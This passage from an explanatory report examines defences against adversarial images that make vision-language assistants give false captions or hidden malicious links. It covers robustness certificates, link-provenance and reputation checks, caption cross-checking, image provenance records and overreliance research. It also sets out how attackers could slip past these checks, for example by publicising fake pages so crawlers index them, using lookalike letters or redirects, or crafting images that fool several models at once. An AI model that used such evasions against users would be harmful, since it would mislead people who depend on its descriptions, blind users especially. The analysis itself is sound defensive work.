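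To cover a change of 1/255 to each pixel at the same noise level, the answers would have to agree more than 99.9999999% of the time. Even if every copy gave the same answer, the system would need more than ten billion runs to confirm that rate with 99.9% confidence. With *σ* = 1, about 94% agreement would be enough, but noise that strong would obscure most of the picture. These figures apply only to this kind of smoothing, and other methods directly certify a limit on how much each pixel can change.

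The voting method suits questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a photograph shows a car. Captions of noisy copies will seldom match word for word, so the system would need to group captions that mean the same thing. A certificate guarantees only that the answer will not change, so a wrong answer can be certified too.

### Safety and trust can move in opposite directions

A robust model may make more ordinary mistakes, which users are far more likely to encounter than an attack. In the earlier example, 100 of every million pictures were manipulated. The assistant described 98% of the clean pictures correctly and was fooled by 90 of the manipulated ones. Suppose a robust replacement describes 92% of clean pictures correctly and is fooled by only five manipulated ones. For every million pictures, it would prevent 85 successful attacks but make about 60,000 more ordinary mistakes,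 or roughly 700 for each attack prevented.

The defence could still be worthwhile if most of the extra mistakes were harmless, like naming the wrong flower, and the attacks it prevented would have led to stolen passwords. It would be much harder to justify if the extra mistakes involved medicine labels. If the replacement encoder were right about 97% of clean pictures instead, the number of extra mistakes per attack prevented would fall to about 120, so better accuracy on clean pictures would make the defence much easier to adopt.

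Users would probably trust the safer model less. Someone who uploaded 1,000 clean pictures would get about 80 wrong descriptions instead of 20. In the speed-dating experiments, people relied less on a model after seeing it score badly. Some users might switch to a rival that makes fewer ordinary mistakes but is easier to attack. Schlarmann and colleagues write that most users of machine-learning models won't sacrifice ordinary performance for robustness.

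Users could lose less trust than one would expect from the accuracy figures, because people miss many errors. Users who mostly ask about everyday scenes might hardly notice the difference between the two models, while those who often ask about writing would probably notice it sooner.

If a provider improves only accuracy on clean images, users may trust the model more even though it is just as easy to fool. In the tests described earlier, GPT-5.4 was no harder to mislead than GPT-4o. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* reports that Qwen3-VL, without a defence, scored only 28.7% on captions and 37.9% on questions under attack at 16/255. Newer models can also be more robust, and Qwen3-VL did resist planted recommendations better than Qwen2.5-VL, but better answers on clean images are not evidence of robustness.

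None of the experiments described so far compared how much people relied on a robust model and on an ordinary one. The robustness tests measured only the models' answers, and the trust experiments did not vary how well a model resisted attack. The idea that users would favour the less safe model is therefore only an inference, though a reasonable one, from how people respond to ordinary errors.

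## Checking links and helping users judge captions

A provider can also assume that some images will fool the model and try to limit the consequences. Microsoft (2025) takes this approach to prompt injection, distinguishing probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which use fixed rules to block a particular outcome even when the model has been fooled. Fixed rules suit links because a program can read an address and decide what to do with it. No simple program can check whether a monument's name is right, so most checks on captions leave the final judgement to the user.

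Many safeguards companies have built against prompt injection would miss a manipulated photograph. Microsoft's Spotlighting, for example, marks text from outside sources, sometimes with a special character between the words, so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions. A photograph whose pixels have been adjusted to produce a false caption usually contains no text to mark. Ding and colleagues' attack is a partial exception because it includes very faint text.

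### Which addresses an assistant may open

One fixed rule is to accept only addresses from a known source. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the feature that lets Claude open web pages works only with addresses that came from the user, from a search or an earlier page, or from tools that the developer runs. Claude cannot use it to open an address that Claude composed, so it could not open a hidden link, which appears only in its own reply. But the rule does not cover links that a person clicks. A user could also paste the address into their next message and ask Claude to open it, and it would then seem to count as an address from the user.

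OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a crawler that records public web addresses without access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT may load a page automatically only if its exact address is in that record. Otherwise, it tries another site or shows the user a warning with the address and the option to copy or open it.

This check is meant to stop private data from leaking. An attacker might trick the model into loading a URL that ends with the user's email address, then read the email address in the website's logs. Such a URL is unlikely to be on the public web already. The traveller's booking link, however, contains nothing private and is the same for every victim, so a fraudster could publish the fake ticket page, link to it from a few public sites and wait for the crawler to find it before posting the photograph. OpenAI acknowledges that the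 check does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or that a site won't try to trick its visitors.

OpenAI has the same concern about links that people click. Its *ChatGPT generated links* explains that a link to a car-search page can reveal that the user lives in London, and that the app asks users to approve certain links before visiting them. *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes Safe Url, which detects when a link would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation, then asks the user for confirmation or blocks the transfer. A fixed malicious address may contain no information from the conversation, in which case Safe Url would not detect it.

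### Checking a site's reputation

Google and Microsoft also check whether a link leads to a site with a bad reputation. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how Gemini uses Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, to replace unsafe links with the words "suspicious link removed". Gandhi's *SafeLinks Protection for Links Generated by M365 Copilot Chat and Office Apps* (2025) explains that Microsoft's Copilot Chat checks a link when the user clicks it. This can catch a site that acquires a bad reputation after the answer appears. According to Miller's *Defender for Office 365 Protects M365 Copilot Chat* (2025), the basic warnings cost nothing extra and encourage users to turn back.

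Gandhi reports that Copilot Chat no longer removes a link if the address appears in the material it used to write the reply. This suggests that it may still remove links whose addresses do not appear in that material, which would include most hidden links. Gandhi does not explain how Copilot Chat treats an address from an uploaded picture.

The next table compares three checks for a link that the user might click. The entries follow from how the checks work and are not test results.

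| Where the link leads | Reputation check | Exact address already public | Address must come from the user or a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site registered yesterday | Probably passes | Warning | Blocked |
| A fake page the attacker has publicised for weeks | Passes until someone reports it | Passes | Blocked unless a search finds it |
| A fake page on a well-known hosting service | May pass because the service is genuine | Passes once the crawler finds it | Blocked unless a search finds it |
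| A hacked page on a genuine site | May pass until someone reports it | Usually passes | Blocked unless a search finds it |

The third row has already happened without any image, when Perplexity returned a fake Wells Fargo page hosted on Google's free website service.

A list of trusted sites has similar gaps. OpenAI points out that many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other sites, so a link can begin at a trusted address and end at the attacker's. A provider could follow the redirects before showing the link, but the attacker might change the destination later. Lookalike letters are another problem. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warned developers that an address spelled with a Cyrillic "а" can look identical to amazon.com and get past a filter.

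Showing a link's full destination helps only people who know what the address should be. A bank customer may recognise the bank's address, but the traveller has never heard of the ticket office. Someone using a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud, would have to listen to a long string of characters, so having the app read out the site's name first would help.

### Links that come from a picture

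An app could apply the rule in the last column to every link it displays. It would collect the addresses in the user's messages and any search results, and use a separate text-reading program to find addresses printed in the picture. If an address in the reply matched none of these, the app would leave it out or at least not make it clickable. If the address matched one on a poster in the photograph, the app would show it as plain text with a note that it came from the picture.

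This rule would work even if nobody detected the manipulation. An attacker who fully controlled the model's words still could not make the app display a clickable link to a page that no search had found. The rule would also protect blind and sighted users equally, because nobody has to notice a warning. None of the company documents discussed here describes such a rule for uploaded pictures, although Microsoft mentions blocking "certain untrusted links" in general.

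The main drawback of a strict rule is that it would also remove the useful addresses that assistants often give from memory. In Netcraft's test, about two-thirds of the different domains the models suggested belonged to the right company. The assistant could instead search for the page and link to the result, but an attacker could plant the name of an invented ticket agency so that the search leads to the fraudulent page. A planted phone number would avoid the link rules altogether, and Alex Rivlin lost money to a scam that used a phone number.

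Fixed rules are also quick to change. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) explains that Google manages its link rules centrally and can respond to a new threat faster by changing them than by retraining a model. One victim's report could therefore protect everyone else who uploads the same photograph, at least until the attacker posts another photograph with a new address.

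### Comparing captions

A user who doubts a caption can ask a second assistant. This works well if the manipulation affects the two models differently, as when three commercial models described one altered picture as three different people. It works less well against an attacker who targeted several models at once.

Ding and colleagues' results show how much the choice of assistants matters when comparing their answers. Their images produced the answer "None of the above" from GPT-4o 82% of the time, from Gemini 2.5 79% of the time and from Claude 4.5 only 2% of the time. If they used the same 100 pictures for each model, between 61 and 79 of them fooled both GPT-4o and Gemini, so someone who compared only those two would usually have seen them agree. Claude would have given a different answer for all but at most two of the pictures that fooled both. The comparison therefore depends on including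 a resistant model, and users have no easy way of knowing which one that is.

Many blind people already use this check, though it takes time when each tool is a separate app. The display of nine descriptions that Chen and colleagues tested would be quicker, but their study did not include manipulated images.

Assistants also disagree when nobody is attacking them. If two assistants each describe 98% of clean pictures correctly and make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on about 4% of pictures. In a million pictures, that is about 40,000 disagreements, compared with 90 successful attacks in the earlier example. A disagreement is therefore very weak evidence of an attack, though it is still a good reason to look again.

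An app can also ask one model about several altered copies of the picture, such as one cropped, one rotated and one compressed, and check whether the answers agree. This leaves the original caption intact, unlike processing every upload before captioning it. Rotation stopped about a third of Bai and colleagues' successful privacy pictures from working, so a rotated copy would have exposed those, provided that the original answers did not also change for ordinary reasons. But an attacker can look for pixel changes that still work after cropping and rotation.

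A new photograph is a much better test when the object is within reach. A blind person who finds a product picture on a pharmacy's website could photograph the box when it arrives and compare the assistant's descriptions of the two pictures. The new picture won't contain the attacker's pixel changes, though the assistant may still make an ordinary mistake.

### Where the picture came from

C2PA is an open technical standard for recording an image's history, which can show whether somebody has altered the image. A camera or editing program that uses the standard can attach a signed record to the file, and this record includes a kind of digital fingerprint of the image. If an attacker changes even a few pixels, the fingerprint no longer matches, and software that checks it can report the change.

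The attacker can remove the record. Websites may also strip it when they resize a file, and many genuine pictures have no record, so users can infer little from its absence. An attacker could also sign the altered picture under another name. A valid record is therefore most useful when it comes from a source the user already trusts, such as a news agency. It then shows that the file has not changed since the agency signed it, but not that the caption is correct.

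If a photograph has no signed record, searching for earlier copies may help. If the assistant names one monument in the copy from social media and another in an older copy from a museum's website, the user has a reason to doubt the first answer. An attacker could avoid this check by using a photograph that has never appeared online. Blind users can benefit from both signed records and searches if the app puts the findings into words, but they could not use an unlabelled icon in the corner of the picture.

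### Marking claims that the picture cannot support

A caption often mixes what the picture shows with what the model has added. In "a stone tower beside a river, with tickets available online", a viewer could confirm the tower and the river from the picture, but not the tickets. An app could label the claim about tickets as information from outside the picture. Blind participants in Chen and colleagues' test noticed some of this kind of speculation on their own.

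*Beyond Being Accurate* describes Seamful XAI, a broader design idea from Ehsan and colleagues. In this approach, designers reveal selected limitations of a system so that people can adjust how much they rely on it. For a caption, this could mean telling a blind user which details the picture shows clearly and which the model has guessed.

When an image has been manipulated, a model that checks its own caption will probably use the same corrupted numbers and label its mistake as supported. A fixed rule would be safer for some types of claim. For example, the app could mark every phone number, web address and instruction to buy something as unsupported unless the separate text-reading program finds it in the picture. That program could also compare the dose in a caption with the number printed on a medicine box. Neither check would catch a false name for a monument, which is the kind of claim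 a caption is supposed to make.

| Check | Can a blind user do it alone? | How an attacker might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask several assistants | Yes | Make an image that fools all of them |
| Compare altered copies | Yes, if the app makes them | Find changes that survive the alterations |
| Photograph the object again | Yes, if it is within reach | Choose an object far away |
| Check the image's history | Yes, if the app reads it out | Remove the record |
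| Mark unsupported claims | Yes, if the labels are words | Plant a claim that looks like normal description |

### Interventions meant to reduce overreliance

Most experiments on calibrating reliance have studied ordinary mistakes. Their results are relevant to attacks only if the information that helped people would still be accurate for a manipulated image.

A statement that an assistant is right 98% of the time would appear unchanged beside a manipulated photograph, so it would not warn users about that image. It might even help the attacker, because claims of high accuracy led people in Yin and colleagues' experiments to rely more on a model.

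Uncertainty wording can vary from one answer to the next. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested such wording on 404 people who answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers. The improvement seems to have come from less overreliance on wrong answers, though some overreliance remained. Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

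This would help against an adversarial image only if the assistant expressed more doubt about it than about a clean one. The experiments on model confidence give little reason to expect that, since attackers reversed several internal measures of confidence. An attacker could also use expressed doubt to deceive, because a careful tone can make a false medical answer sound more like a doctor's. When Fan and colleagues designed persuasive explanations for wrong answers, they included reasoning that acknowledges uncertainty among the styles available to the attacker.

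Another approach makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, called such designs cognitive forcing and tested them on 199 people who chose healthier replacements for ingredients in meals. One design made people decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion. Another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only when they asked. People followed wrong suggestions significantly less often with these designs than with simpler displays that only explained the suggestion or stated its uncertainty. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

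Thinking first helps only if the user knows something relevant. Most people have some idea which foods are high in carbohydrates, but the traveller can't guess what the monument is and would learn nothing by waiting 30 seconds. Cognitive forcing might therefore protect a sighted person from a caption that calls a bus a giraffe, but that person needs little help because they can see the bus.

The benefits may also not reach some of the people most at risk. Buçinca and colleagues found that their designs helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than those who don't. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the most easily persuaded participants were younger, had less formal education or already trusted AI a great deal. The two studies measured different traits, so the people who benefited less and the people who were most easily persuaded may not overlap much.

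Jones and colleagues told people the right answer after each conversation, which more than halved reliance on the unhelpful chatbot and increased reliance on the helpful one. But a person with a single photograph rarely gets such feedback, and someone who had received truthful feedback on 100 clean pictures might trust the manipulated one even more.

Making people more cautious in general can also lead them to reject correct answers. Suppose, using invented rates, that a prompt to think leads users to accept 40% of wrong captions instead of 60%, and 90% of correct ones instead of 95%. In the earlier example of a million pictures, users would accept 18 fewer planted captions and about 4,000 fewer ordinary mistakes, but they would also reject about 49,000 more correct captions. A provider could more easily justify such a prompt for medicine labels, where an ordinary mistake is serious, than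 as a defence against rare attacks.

### Warning fatigue

Frequent false alarms can train users to click through warnings without thinking. OpenAI gives this as one reason for not restricting ChatGPT to a short list of trusted sites, but offers no measurements. Data from web browsers suggest that people's responses depend on the kind of warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. People continued past no more than about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings, but past 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates. Certificate warnings often appear on harmless sites, which may explain part of the difference.

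A warning on every uploaded picture would probably have the same result, since only about one picture in 11,000 in the earlier example contains a successful attack. A warning that appeared only when a caption contained a link would be right 31% of the time and interrupt users about 290 times per million pictures. If people heeded three-quarters of these warnings, about the lowest rate for phishing warnings in the browser study, they would avoid roughly 67 of the 90 malicious links and about 150 harmless ones. The figures would be much worse for an assistant that cites web pages in most of its answers, unless it warned only about links that no search had found.

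A warning has to tell users something they can act on. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* advises people to avoid links from untrustworthy sources, but a user who gets a hidden link from Gemini is likely to think Gemini is the source. "This address was not in your picture or in any search result" would be more useful, and a screen reader could read it aloud. Microsoft asks for the user's consent before some actions, such as sending an email that Copilot has drafted. The sender can check the draft, but a traveller who has asked for tickets has no similar way to judge a booking page and will probably agree to open it.
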